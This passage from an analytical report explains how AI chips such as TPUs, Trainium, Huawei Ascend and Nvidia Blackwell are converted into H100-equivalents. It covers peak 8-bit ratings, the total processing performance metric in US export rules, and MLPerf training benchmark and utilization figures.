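In April 2026, Google announced two more chips, the TPU 8t for training and the TPU 8i for inference. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) gives peak FP4 rates of 12.6 PFLOP/s for the 8t and 10.1 PFLOP/s for the 8i. The 8-bit rule excludes FP4, so an analyst has to work out the 8-bit rates another way.

Gupta and Mugazambi write that the 8t's native FP4 support doubles the throughput of its matrix units, which implies about 6.3 PFLOP/s at 8 bits, or 3.2 H100e. The largest 8t system has 9,600 chips, so it would count as roughly 30,600 H100e. Dividing the 121 exaflops of FP4 that ServeTheHome reports for the whole system by the H100's 8-bit rate would double that count.

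The sources seem to conflict on the 8i's FP8 speed. heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* puts a pod of 1,152 chips at up to 11.6 exaflops in FP8, or 10.1 PFLOP/s per chip, which is the figure Google gives for FP4. Both could be right if the 8i runs FP4 no faster than FP8, and the chip would then count as 5.1 H100e. If heise online mislabeled an FP4 total and the 8i too runs FP4 twice as fast as FP8, the chip counts as only about 2.5 H100e.

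The higher ratio looks more likely. Gupta and Mugazambi describe native FP4 as a feature of the 8t but don't mention it for the 8i, and heise online reports that Google focused on FP8 and INT8 for the 8i. The 8i would then count as 1.6 times an 8t, even though the 8t has the higher FP4 rating and Google built it for training.

The ambiguity matters for current totals. Broadcom, which turns Google's TPU designs into finished chips, began production shipments of the 8i in the quarter it reported in September 2026, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Broadcom's TPU shipments in the third quarter at roughly 800,000 chips and 2 million H100e. Chip shipments rose about 65% from the previous quarter, while capacity doubled. The average of 2.5 H100e per chip is higher than the v7's ratio, which suggests that the total includes some eighth-generation chips, although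 both figures are rounded. Every 100,000 8i chips add about 255,000 or 510,000 H100e, depending on which 8-bit rate is correct. Google has also announced an 8i Max with double the 8i's compute, and the same uncertainty would apply to it.

### Amazon's Trainium chips

Amazon's Trainium2 is easier to convert. Epoch AI uses a dense 8-bit peak of 1,299 TFLOP/s for the chip. The H100's peak is 1,979 TFLOP/s, so one Trainium2 is about 0.66 H100e.

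Epoch AI also uses this ratio to estimate the capacity of Anthropic, the AI company that develops the Claude models and the largest outside user of Trainium. An OpenAI memo to investors put Anthropic's data centers at about 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025. To convert power into H100e, Epoch AI needs to know how much each type of chip delivers per megawatt:

H100e per megawatt = conversion ratio × 1,000,000 ÷ watts per chip

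A Trainium2 needs about 871 watts, including its share of the server and other computing equipment, so a megawatt of them provides about 754 H100e. Epoch AI's figure for the rest of Anthropic's fleet, a mix of Nvidia chips and TPUs, is 977 H100e per megawatt. Trainium2s probably make up around half of the fleet by power, but raising the assumed share from 20% to 80% only lowers the estimate of Anthropic's capacity from 1.3 million H100e to 1.11 million.

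Amazon's older Trainium1 and Inferentia2 chips have about 30% of the Trainium2's peak throughput, or roughly 0.2 H100e each. The Trainium3 became generally available in December 2025, but Epoch AI left it out of its February 2026 model update because Amazon had not disclosed how many it had delivered. Epoch acknowledged that this might make its total for Amazon too low. One of the few public figures was a year-old Morgan Stanley forecast that about 180,000 would be produced in 2025.

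### Chinese chips and the H20

Peak ratings for Chinese chips are less dependable, so some of their ratios are ranges.

| Chip | 16-bit (TFLOP/s) | 8-bit (TFLOP/s or TOP/s) | Ratio at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 280–400 | 560–800 | 0.28–0.40 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 780–800 | 1,500–1,600 (assumed) | 0.76–0.81 |
| Cambricon Siyuan 590 | 345 | 512 | 0.26 |
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 296 | 0.15 |

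The most commonly quoted 16-bit rate for the Ascend 910B is 320 TFLOP/s, but Huawei has several versions of the chip, with ratings from 280 to 400. The INT8 ratings are twice as high. For the 910C, most sources give 800 TFLOP/s, which may be a rounded figure, and SemiAnalysis gives 780. Epoch AI's *Methodology* notes that the 910C has no published INT8 rating and assumes it is about double the 16-bit one. This is plausible because the 910B follows that pattern, but the TPU v4 accepts 8-bit numbers without processing them any faster than 16-bit ones. If the same were true of the 910C, its ratio to the H100 would be about 0.40 instead of 0.8.

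The Siyuan 590, designed by the Beijing company Cambricon, has two ratings that are hard to reconcile. Epoch AI uses a reported INT8 rate of 512 TOP/s, which gives 0.26 H100e. A slide attributed to a Cambricon co-founder lists 345 TFLOP/s at FP16, which is 0.35 of the H100's 16-bit rate. If both figures are correct, the chip runs only 1.5 times as fast at 8 bits as at 16, an unusually small gain for an accelerator. One of the figures may be wrong, or they may describe different versions of the chip.

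Other evidence favors the lower ratio. Business Today says the Siyuan 590 delivers roughly 80% of an A100's performance, and 512 TOP/s is 82% of the A100's INT8 rate, but the FP16 figure would make the chip 11% faster than an A100. A third estimate, based on the export-control measure of total processing performance, gives a ratio of 0.28.

The H20 has the lowest ratio in the table because Nvidia cut the arithmetic throughput of its Hopper design to sell the chip in China under US export rules. Analysts cited by Reuters estimated that Nvidia shipped about a million H20s in 2024, which would be 150,000 H100e. Huawei's roughly 450,000 Ascends from that year equal about 180,000 H100e. On this scale, Huawei supplied more computing capacity with fewer than half as many chips, although the H20 is much stronger at inference than its ratio suggests.

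### Carrying the uncertainty into a total

Epoch AI estimates Huawei's total with a Monte Carlo simulation so that the result reflects the disagreement between sources over each Ascend's rating. The simulation repeats the conversion many times, each time picking a random value from the plausible range for every uncertain quantity. The median of the resulting totals is the estimate, and the range containing the middle 90% is the interval.

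One run for 2025 might pick 210,000 910Bs at 620 TOP/s and 580,000 910Cs at 1,570. The fleet would then come to:

(210,000 × 620 + 580,000 × 1,570) ÷ 1,979 = about 526,000 H100e

Across all the runs, Epoch AI estimates 530,000 H100e for 2025, with a 90% interval of 450,000 to 620,000. About 460,000 of these come from 910Cs and 70,000 from 910Bs. For 2024, when Huawei made mostly 910Bs, the estimate is 180,000, with an interval of 130,000 to 240,000.

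The chip ratings account for only part of that spread. If Huawei made exactly 200,000 910Bs and 600,000 910Cs in 2025, as in Epoch AI's best estimates, the total is 511,000 H100e with the lowest ratings for both chips and 566,000 with the highest. This range is about a third as wide as the published interval, so most of the uncertainty for 2025 comes from the number of chips. The ratings mattered more in 2024 because the 910B has the wider range of specifications.

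Analysts disagree about how many Ascends Huawei made in 2025 and about the mix of models. SemiAnalysis projected 152,000 910Bs and 653,000 910Cs, whereas Bernstein, an investment research firm, estimated 350,000 of each. At the midpoints of the rating ranges, SemiAnalysis' figures give about 560,000 H100e. Bernstein's give about 390,000, which is below Epoch AI's interval. Epoch AI puts more weight on SemiAnalysis because its estimate is much more detailed and it has expertise in semiconductors. The US Commerce Department put the total at 200,000 Ascends, but Epoch AI suspects that this figure covered only chips made entirely within China.

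Epoch AI's simulation varies the 910C's 8-bit rate between about 1,500 and 1,600 TOP/s, but it excludes the possibility that the chip is no faster at 8 bits than at 16. In that case, the 910Cs would contribute about 230,000 H100e and Huawei's 2025 total would be around 300,000, far outside the interval. Huawei's output in H100e would also have risen about 1.9-fold between 2024 and 2025 instead of 2.9-fold, because the 910C made up much more of production in 2025. The interval is therefore best read as the uncertainty that remains if the 910C does double its rate at 8 bits.

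### Errors in the ratio and errors in the count

The main problem in estimating Trainium2 capacity was the chip count, not the conversion ratio. Epoch AI's first estimate, published in January 2026, put the total at about 2.5 million chips. Amazon then announced on February 5 that more than 1.4 million had "landed". Epoch AI's *Changelog* records a correction on March 23 that lowered the capacity estimate from about 1.64 million H100e to 920,000, at 0.66 H100e per chip. The difference equals nearly 5% of the world total that Epoch AI had announced in January.

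The overestimate came from extrapolating from two large data centers in Indiana and Mississippi. Using satellite images and Amazon's statements, Epoch AI estimated that these sites held about a million Trainium2s at the end of 2025. It then estimated their share of all Trainium2s. One version of the calculation assumes that the sites held 70–85% of Anthropic's Trainium2s and that Anthropic used 60–90% of the total, which puts the sites' share between 42% and 77%. The model's central estimate is 1.9 million chips in total, with an interval of 1.3 to 2.7 million. If Amazon's figure and the estimate for the two sites are both right, the actual share was about 74%, close to the top of the range.

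Epoch AI had warned that it was least confident in its Trainium figures. Amazon's disclosure leaves some uncertainty in the count because "landed" could mean delivered or operating, and because Amazon made it five weeks after the end of the year. Epoch AI suggests a margin of perhaps 10%, or about 92,000 H100e either way.

Cambricon's chip count, by contrast, is fairly reliable, but its ratio is doubtful. According to its annual report, it sold 117,436 chips of all kinds in 2025. Epoch AI subtracts about 7,200 small chips for devices outside data centers, which it estimates from their revenue, leaving 110,232 Siyuan 590s. Even if that subtraction were completely wrong, the count would be off by less than 7%. Using the FP16 figure instead of the INT8 one, however, would raise the total by 35%, from about 28,500 H100e to 38,500.

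An error in the chip count matters less when each chip is worth few H100e. Estimates of Amazon's 2024 output of older Trainium and Inferentia chips range from about 200,000 to a million, but at 0.2 H100e each, that is a difference of only about 160,000 H100e. Epoch AI leaves out Meta's in-house MTIA chips. Meta has deployed hundreds of thousands of them, but most are probably older models with a small fraction of an H100's throughput. Epoch AI estimates that all the companies missing from its sales data probably account for less than 10% of the world's stock.

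An analyst who has the right ratios and nearly the right number of chips can still get total capacity wrong by misjudging how many chips of each model there are. This is a particular risk with TPUs, because Google does not disclose how many of each generation it buys and a v6e counts as 4.7 times a v5e. In January 2026, after expert feedback, Epoch AI revised its assumptions and concluded that Google had switched to newer generations faster than Epoch had thought. The revision raised the estimated number of TPUs by only 5% but their estimated H100e capacity by 36%.

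## Total processing performance in US export rules

US export rules measure a chip's arithmetic performance by its total processing performance (TPP), which removes much of the choice between 8-bit and 16-bit ratings. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security uses TPP to decide which chips need an export license, and in 2025 it tried to use TPP to limit how much computing capacity countries could buy. Dividing a chip's TPP by the H100's gives a conversion ratio, which Dean's forecast uses to define an H100e.

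### The definition

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) sets out the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate, in trillions per second, for multiplying two numbers and adding a third. The 2 follows the convention on datasheets, which count each multiply-add as two operations. TPP is therefore just the datasheet's TFLOP/s or TOP/s multiplied by the number of bits. For the H100, the two common ratings give:

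- 16-bit: 989 × 16 = 15,824
- 8-bit: 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

The small difference comes from rounding. Halving the number of bits doubles the H100's throughput, so the product of the two stays the same. Likewise, in the regulation's own example, a chip reaches a TPP of 4,800 with either 600 TOP/s at 8 bits or 300 TFLOP/s at 16 bits.

The technical notes also specify that only dense ratings count. If a chip's TPP varies by number format, the highest value applies. If the two numbers being multiplied have different lengths, the longer one sets the bit length. The exporter must use the highest rate that the manufacturer claims in its manual or brochure, and add together the performance of all the processing units on the chip.

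The bureau wrote these notes because the first version of the rule, from October 2022, was ambiguous. It multiplied bits by "TOPS" without defining an operation, and companies complained that the industry had no consistent definition. An exporter who counted a multiply-add as one operation instead of two would have halved the chip's score.

### From TPP to H100-equivalents

The conversion uses the H100's TPP as the divisor:

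Conversion ratio = the chip's TPP ÷ 15,832

The table compares the results with Epoch AI's 8-bit rule. The TPPs for the H20, Ascend 910B and Siyuan 590 come from a report by the investment firm Bernstein, which Epoch AI cites. The others follow from the chips' published ratings.

| Chip | TPP | Ratio by TPP | Ratio at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Google TPU v4 | 4,400 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
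| Cambricon Siyuan 590 | 4,493 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Nvidia A100 | 4,992 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 5,120 | 0.32 | 0.28–0.40 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 12,480–12,800 | 0.79–0.81 | 0.76–0.81 |
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 15,832 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Google TPU v7 | 36,912 | 2.33 | 2.33 |
| Nvidia GB200 (one GPU) | 40,000 | 2.53 | 2.53 |
| Nvidia GB300 (one GPU) | 60,000 | 3.79 | 2.53 |

The two methods give the same result for any chip that, like the H100, doubles its speed each time the number of bits halves. They give different results for the TPU v4, which is no faster at 8 bits than at 16. Its TPP is 2,200 at 8 bits, but the rules use the higher 16-bit score, so its ratio to the H100 is the same as in 16-bit work.

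This also makes TPP useful for the Ascend 910C, which has no published 8-bit rating. Its TPP is about 12,800 whether or not it runs faster at 8 bits. Epoch AI's best estimates of Huawei's 2025 output are 200,000 910Bs and 600,000 910Cs. Using the table's figures, that is about 550,000 H100e, without any assumption about 8-bit speed. However, if the 910C is no faster at 8 bits, that total overstates what the chips can do for a developer who works in 8-bit formats.

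The GB300 gains the most from the highest-score rule because its FP4 rate is three times its FP8 rate. It scores 60,000 in FP4 and 40,000 in FP8. In the worked example of Nvidia's shipments from the second quarter of 2025, using TPP would raise the total from 1.90 million H100e to 2.17 million, entirely because of the B300s.

The Siyuan 590's disputed ratings of 512 TOP/s in INT8 and 345 TFLOP/s in FP16 correspond to TPPs of 4,096 and 5,520. Bernstein's TPP of 4,493 falls between them but matches neither, and would require about 562 TOP/s at 8 bits or 281 TFLOP/s at 16 bits. If both disputed ratings were correct, the legal TPP would be the higher value, 5,520, and the chip's ratio to the H100 would be 0.35.

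### License thresholds and performance density

Under the 2023 rule, a TPP of 4,800 (0.30 H100e) is enough by itself to put a data center chip in the most tightly controlled category. The A100 exceeds this threshold by only 4%.

With no other test, a manufacturer could avoid the limit by selling smaller chips. Cutting an H100 into quarters would give four chips with a TPP of about 3,960 each, and a buyer could connect them again. The Bureau of Industry and Security added a second measure to prevent this:

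Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimeters

The area used to calculate performance density includes only logic dies made with non-planar transistors, so adding silicon from an older process doesn't lower the density. An H100 die measures 814 mm², which gives a density of 19.4. If the H100 were split into four equal chips, each would have a quarter of the TPP and a quarter of the area, so its density would also be 19.4.

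The 2023 rule combines the two measures in two tiers:

| Tier | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Most restricted | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Most restricted | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Less restricted | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| Less restricted | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |

Chips a quarter the size of an H100 would fall in the most restricted tier. Dividing the H100 into ten chips would still avoid the restrictions in theory, because each would have a TPP of 1,583, below the floor of 1,600, but the buyer would have to link ten times as many chips.

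Nvidia designed the H20 to fall just under these limits. Its TPP is 2,368, below the 2,400 threshold. Because it uses the same large die as the H100, its density is about 2.9, below the 3.2 threshold. With a die smaller than 740 mm², the same TPP would have required a license. The rule thus pushed Nvidia toward a chip with as much silicon as an H100 but only 15% of its TPP. To go slightly over 2,400 without a license, Nvidia would have had to keep the density below 1.6. That takes at least 1,500 mm² of silicon, more than manufacturers can normally print as a single die.

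Nvidia had also redesigned chips to fall outside the 2022 rule, which controlled only chips with both high arithmetic throughput and fast connections to other chips. The A800 and H800 kept the arithmetic throughput of the A100 and H100 but had slower connections. The 2023 rule dropped the connection test, and both chips became subject to the controls. Epoch AI estimates that the A800 and H800 brought in about 20% of Nvidia's AI chip revenue through late 2023, and the H20 about 13% from February 2024 to April 2025.

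### Limits on whole countries

A per-chip threshold does not stop a buyer from building a large cluster from permitted chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), published in the last days of the Biden administration, therefore required licenses for advanced chips worldwide and took the quantity of computing power into account. It placed few restrictions on close allies and gave most other countries an allocation.

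The base allocation was a cumulative 790 million TPP per country, according to MP-IDSA's *Computational Resource Control*, an analysis from an Indian defense think tank. Dividing by the H100's TPP explains the number that the government gave the public:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = about 49,900 H100s

The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rounded this to "50,000 advanced GPUs". Governments that aligned their export controls and technology security with those of the US could double it to 100,000.

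These allocations limited computing capacity rather than the number of chips, so a country could have used the same allocation for about 158,000 A100s, 19,750 GB200 GPUs or 13,200 GB300 GPUs. H20s would not have counted, because the allocations covered only the most restricted tier of chips.

Companies could also qualify for their own allocations. Clifford Chance's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) puts the limit for an approved company headquartered outside the allied group at 320,000 advanced GPUs over two years, or about 5.1 billion TPP at the H100's rating. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* says chips shipped under a company's allocation would not count toward the host country's. The national allocation of 50,000 H100e therefore did not cap a country's computing capacity, since a single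 approved company could have installed several times that amount there.

Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply. Shortly before that date, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, told officials not to enforce it and promised a replacement, according to Tom's Hardware's *America’s AI chip rules keep changing*.

Parts of the rule were still in the regulations more than a year later. The copy on CustomsMobile, last checked for updates on August 26, 2026, still has instructions for exporting to a country with a TPP allocation. Given the order not to enforce the rule, this wording is poor evidence that any country's cap is in effect. The same passage requires every applicant for an AI chip license to report the total TPP of each item, so fleet totals in TPP are still part of the licensing process.

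### The 2026 rule on H200-class chips

In December 2025, President Trump announced that the US would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X to China in return for a 25% fee, according to JD Supra. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on January 15. Before then, the bureau presumed that it would deny such licenses. It now reviews them case by case if the chip is below two limits:

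- TPP of less than 21,000, or 1.33 H100e
- Total memory bandwidth of less than 6,500 GB/s

The H200 is well within both limits, with a TPP of 15,832 and memory bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s, so the bureau appears to have set the limits to fit that chip. A standalone B200, at 36,000, is far over the TPP limit.

The bandwidth limit addresses a weakness in the 2023 thresholds that the H20 had exposed. TPP measures only arithmetic, and the thresholds did not include memory bandwidth. The H20 has about 4,000 GB/s of it, more than the H100, which makes the chip strong at inference. When the US government restricted H20 sales in April 2025, Nvidia told investors that the new license requirement also covered any chip matching the H20's memory or interconnect bandwidth.

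The 2026 definition of memory bandwidth covers memory both inside and outside the chip's package. Exporters must count any memory connection they leave out of that figure as interconnect bandwidth, which makes bandwidth hard to hide. They must also report interconnect bandwidth, memory capacity and peak power, but the rule sets no numerical limits on these. An independent US laboratory must confirm the performance figures before each shipment, although it can test a sample instead of every chip.

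For each product, the rules also cap the total TPP exported to China and Macau at 50% of the total TPP shipped to customers for use in the US since the product's US launch. When an application covers a single model, the TPP per chip cancels out, so the limit is half the number of chips shipped for US use.

If American customers had received a million H200s, Nvidia could apply to send up to 500,000 to China, or 7.9 billion TPP. That is ten times the base allocation that the Diffusion rule would have given a country such as Singapore, and nearly as much as Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2025 output. The allowance would grow with American sales, and each additional eligible product would have its own allowance.

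This cap gives manufacturers a different incentive from the earlier thresholds. A chip designed only for China would have no American sales, so its cap would be zero. A chip must also have been already on sale in the US when the bureau published the rule. Half a GB200 package would have a TPP of 20,000 and could fall below the numerical limit, but it would not qualify because it would be a new product.

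US trade law now uses the same two measures. A 25% tariff on certain semiconductors, described in EMSNow's *A Mixed Bag of Chips*, applies to products with a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 and a memory bandwidth in a range that starts above 4,000 GB/s. The H100 and H200 have the same TPP, but only the H200's memory bandwidth is high enough to fall within the range.

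## Converting by training benchmark results

Peak throughput and TPP come from a chip's specifications. A training benchmark instead times the chip on a real task, so the result also depends on memory, chip-to-chip links and software. MLPerf Training, a suite run by the industry consortium MLCommons, is the main public source of these times. It measures how fast a system trains a model to a set quality level, according to MLCommons' *MLPerf Training*. Chip makers, server makers and cloud companies test their own systems and submit the times. The four most recent rounds are v5.0 (June 2025), v5.1 (November 2025), v6.0 (June 2026) and v6.1 (November 2026).

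### From minutes to a ratio

A time is only meaningful together with the number of chips that achieved it, so the method multiplies the two:

Chip-minutes = number of chips × minutes to reach the target

Conversion ratio = the H100's chip-minutes ÷ the other chip's chip-minutes

The largest test in v5.1 was training Llama 3.1 405B, a language model with 405 billion parameters. Nvidia reports that 2,560 Blackwell GPUs trained it to the target in 18.79 minutes, or about 48,100 chip-minutes. That was three times as fast as the same number of Hopper GPUs, so the Hoppers needed roughly 144,300 chip-minutes. Each Blackwell GPU counts as 3.0 H100e on this task, compared with 2.53 by peak throughput.

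Nvidia compares against "Hopper" without specifying whether it used the H100 or the H200. If it used the H200, the ratio to the H100 could be slightly higher, because the H200's better memory may make it a little faster. Nvidia also notes that performance per GPU is not an official MLPerf metric.

Comparing training times without chip counts can be very misleading. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Blackwell Sweeps Every MLPerf 6.0 Benchmark With No Competition In Sight* (2026) gives Nvidia a 13-fold lead over AMD on Llama 3.1 8B, with times of 4.46 and 58.63 minutes, but the Nvidia system had 1,024 GB200 GPUs and the AMD system had 16 MI350Xs. Comparing chip-minutes is misleading too, because large clusters waste more of their capacity. AMD's entry used about 940 chip-minutes and Nvidia's about 4,570, which makes AMD look almost five times as efficient. The same list has an entry with 16 GB200 GPUs, which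 took 49.05 minutes, so at equal size a GB200 GPU is 1.2 times as fast as an MI350X.

### Blackwell against the H100

Nvidia's results on Llama 3.1 405B imply that the GB200's ratio rose from 2.1 in June (v5.0) to 3.0 in November (v5.1). The hardware was the same in both rounds, but the ratio went from below the peak ratio to above it. The June figure is calculated from the 42% rise in performance per Blackwell GPU between the rounds, which means the June entry must have used about 68,300 chip-minutes, and it uses the same Hopper result for comparison. A company with the same 100,000 GB200 GPUs in both months would have had 210,000 H100e in June and 300,000 in November.

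Much of the gain came from number formats. In v5.1, Nvidia trained all of its language models in NVFP4, its version of FP4, and switched to FP8 for the last few steps to protect accuracy. MLPerf rules allow this as long as the model reaches the target. An advantage of converting by benchmark results is that analysts don't have to decide whether to count FP4 throughput, because it counts to the extent that it shortens the run.

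In another v5.1 announcement, Nvidia reports that the GB300 delivers more than four times Hopper's performance on Llama 3.1 405B and nearly five times on Llama 2 70B LoRA. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added parameters and leaving the original ones unchanged.

The LoRA task also allows a comparison between Blackwell systems of similar size. Lambda's *MLPerf Training v5.1* lists 64 standalone B200s at 2.019 minutes, 72 GB200 GPUs at 1.598 and 72 GB300 GPUs at 1.26, or 129, 115 and 91 chip-minutes respectively. Per chip, the B200 achieves 89% of the GB200's performance, close to the 90% implied by their peak ratings. If the GB300 is worth nearly 5 H100e on this task, the GB200 is worth up to about 3.9 and the B200 up to about 3.5.

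| Chip | Task and round | Measured ratio | Peak ratio at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| B200, standalone | Llama 2 70B LoRA, v5.0 | About 3.5 (chained) | 2.27 |
| GB200 | Llama 2 70B LoRA, v5.0 | About 3.9 (chained) | 2.53 |
| GB200 | Llama 3.1 405B, v5.0 | 2.1 | 2.53 |
| GB200 | Llama 3.1 405B, v5.1 | 3.0 | 2.53 |
| GB300 | Llama 3.1 405B, v5.1 | More than 4 | 2.53 |
| GB300 | Llama 2 70B LoRA, v5.1 | Nearly 5 | 2.53 |

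The two chained ratios are the least reliable in the table. They combine Lambda's times with Nvidia's GB300 multiple, which may come from systems of a different size. Lambda also ran its GB300s on newer software than the B200s and GB200s used.

Direct comparisons with the H100 are becoming harder. Wccftech's list of v6.0 times has no Hopper results, and in v6.1 Nvidia compares its newest system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, with the GB300. Nvidia (2026) reports that a GPU in the new system is 1.4 to 2 times as fast as a GB300 GPU, depending on which of seven tasks is run. If a GB300 is 4 H100e, the new GPU is 5.6 to 8 H100e. However, the factor of 4 comes from Llama 3.1 405B, which is no longer one of the tasks, and any error in that factor carries over to the result.

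### Losses in large clusters

The v6.0 results for DeepSeek-V3, a language model with 671 billion parameters, show how much the number of chips affects the score. Wccftech lists times for the GB200 and GB300 at five cluster sizes:

| GPUs | GB200 (minutes) | GB200 (chip-minutes) | GB300 (minutes) | GB300 (chip-minutes) | GB300 ÷ GB200 performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 49.44 | 12,700 | 33.43 | 8,600 | 1.48 |
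| 512 | 27.61 | 14,100 | 17.52 | 9,000 | 1.58 |
| 2,048 | 7.84 | 16,100 | 5.54 | 11,300 | 1.42 |
| 4,096 | 4.38 | 18,000 | 3.09 | 12,700 | 1.42 |
| 8,192 | 3.34 | 27,400 | 2.02 | 16,600 | 1.65 |

The largest GB300 cluster uses nearly twice as many chip-minutes as the smallest to do the same job. In a larger cluster, each chip does less arithmetic between exchanges of data, so communication takes up a larger share of the time. Large clusters also tend to process more examples per step, and the model may then need more examples in total to reach the target.

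At equal cluster sizes, the GB300 is 1.4 to 1.65 times as fast as the GB200. Comparing 8,192 GB300s with 256 GB200s would make the GB300 look about a quarter slower per chip. The per-chip performance loss in larger clusters also depends on the model. On Llama 3.1 405B in v5.1, Nvidia kept 85% of its per-chip performance when it scaled from 512 GPUs to 5,120.

### TPUs

Google has submitted TPU results in only some rounds, and it rarely enters the same tasks at the same sizes as Nvidia. The v5p has one usable comparison, from round v4.1 in 2024, when the suite still included GPT-3. IEEE Spectrum reported that 6,144 v5ps finished in 11.77 minutes and 11,616 H100s in about 3.44. The TPUs therefore used about 72,300 chip-minutes and the H100s about 40,000, which makes one v5p equivalent to 0.55 H100s. An H100 system about half the size of Google's took about 25 seconds longer than the TPUs, which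 gives a ratio of about 0.52. Both results are somewhat better for the v5p than the 0.46 ratio of the chips' peak performance.

The v6e, or Trillium, appeared in preview in the same round, according to Blocks and Files' *AI processing speeds continue to improve in MLPerf Training*. Wccftech's v6.0 list contains only Nvidia and AMD chips. TPUs returned in v6.1. Google (2026) published ten results for that round, some from its seventh-generation TPU, Ironwood, and the rest from Nvidia's Grace Blackwell systems. Eastmoney's *谷歌云公布了第七代Ironwood TPU的10项测试结果* (2026) attributes all ten to Ironwood, which appears to be a mistake.

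Eastmoney does give one Ironwood time. On the suite's new reinforcement learning task, in which a model generates code and learns from the outcome, 640 chips reached the target in 18.02 minutes. Nvidia took 10.44 minutes with 1,024 Vera Rubin GPUs. The two runs used about 11,500 and 10,700 chip-minutes respectively, so an Ironwood appears to be worth 0.93 of a Vera Rubin GPU.

This is a poor basis for a conversion. At 64 GPUs, Vera Rubin was 1.4 times as fast as the GB300 on this task, so chaining the results would make one Ironwood worth 1.3 GB300s, even though Ironwood's 8-bit peak is lower. The Nvidia system had 60% more chips and probably lost more efficiency to scaling. Much of the run also consists of generating code rather than training on it, and the balance between the two phases affects the total time.

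Training speeds published outside MLPerf give a more plausible figure. Google's *Inside the optimization of FP8 training on Ironwood* reports that each of 256 Ironwood chips processed 3,307 tokens per second while training DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek, the Chinese company that made the model, wrote in its 2024 technical report that training took 180,000 H800 hours per trillion tokens. This works out as:

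1,000,000,000,000 ÷ (180,000 × 3,600) = about 1,540 tokens per second per H800

The H800 counts as one H100e by peak throughput, so an Ironwood comes to 2.1 H100e, slightly below the 2.33 implied by its peak throughput. The comparison probably favors Google, because DeepSeek's figure is from a full training run on 2,048 chips with deliberately slowed links, while Google's is from a smaller test with newer software.

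### Utilization

Measured and peak ratios differ mainly because utilization varies between chips. For training, engineers usually report model FLOP/s utilization (MFU), which counts only the arithmetic that the model requires:

MFU = operations the model needs per token × tokens per second per chip ÷ peak throughput

Training a language model takes about six operations per token for each parameter used, excluding attention calculations. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token, so training it takes about 222 billion operations per token. At 3,307 tokens per second, an Ironwood performs 734 TFLOP/s, or 16% of its peak FP8 rate of 4,614 TFLOP/s (Google, 2025). The same calculation for DeepSeek's H800s gives 343 TFLOP/s per chip, or 17% of their peak.

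The table compares these results with those from other tests. SemiAnalysis' *MI300X vs H100 vs H200 Benchmark* (2024) measured large matrix multiplications separately from the rest of a training run. The Llama 3 figure is from Meta's 2024 paper on training that model.

| Chip | Test | Achieved (TFLOP/s) | Peak (TFLOP/s) | Utilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Matrix multiplication, BF16 | 720 | 989 | 73% |
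| H100 | Matrix multiplication, FP8 | 1,280 | 1,979 | 65% |
| AMD MI300X | Matrix multiplication, BF16 | 620 | 1,307 | 47% |
| AMD MI300X | Matrix multiplication, FP8 | 990 | 2,615 | 38% |
| H100 | Training Llama 3 405B on 8,192 chips, BF16 | 430 | 989 | 43% |
| H800 | Training DeepSeek-V3, mostly FP8 | 343 | 1,979 | 17% |
| TPU v7 | Training DeepSeek-V3, BF16 | 575 | 2,307 | 25% |
| TPU v7 | Training DeepSeek-V3, FP8 | 734 | 4,614 | 16% |

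The MI300X has the largest gap between specification and performance. By peak throughput it counts as 1.32 H100e, but SemiAnalysis' tests put it at 0.86 in BF16 and 0.77 in FP8. SemiAnalysis blamed AMD's software for much of the shortfall.

AMD's later results are closer to the specifications. IEEE Spectrum's *Nvidia's Blackwell Conquers Largest LLM Training Benchmark* reports that the MI325X, which has the same peak as the MI300X, matched the H200 on a fine-tuning task in v5.0. That makes it about 1 H100e instead of the 1.32 its peak implies. The MI355X has roughly the same 8-bit peak as a GB200 GPU. In Wccftech's list of v6.0 results, systems with eight MI355Xs took only 5–6% longer than systems with eight GB200 GPUs on both language models they entered. AMD (2026) introduced an FP4 training method in that round, so some of the improvement came from software.

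Power limits cause part of the loss, because large matrix multiplications often force a chip below its maximum clock speed. A chip with a higher power limit can therefore be faster in practice than another with the same 8-bit rating.

In the LoRA task, the whole model fits in one GB300's memory, so the chips no longer have to split it up and exchange intermediate results. Nvidia also doubled the GB300's speed at softmax, a step in the attention calculation that the matrix units don't perform. Neither the extra memory nor the faster softmax affects the chip's 8-bit rating, so two chips with the same peak ratio can have very different measured ratios.

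Shorter number formats tend to lower utilization because they speed up only part of the work. Ironwood's peak doubles from BF16 to FP8, but Google's training speed rose by only 28%, from 2,590 tokens per second to 3,307. If the matrix multiplications ran exactly twice as fast in FP8, they must have taken about 43% of the time in BF16. The rest went to work that FP8 doesn't speed up, such as moving data. Google's *Optimizing frontier model training on TPU v7x (Ironwood)* warns that the chip's main memory can still be a bottleneck for operations that do little arithmetic on each number.

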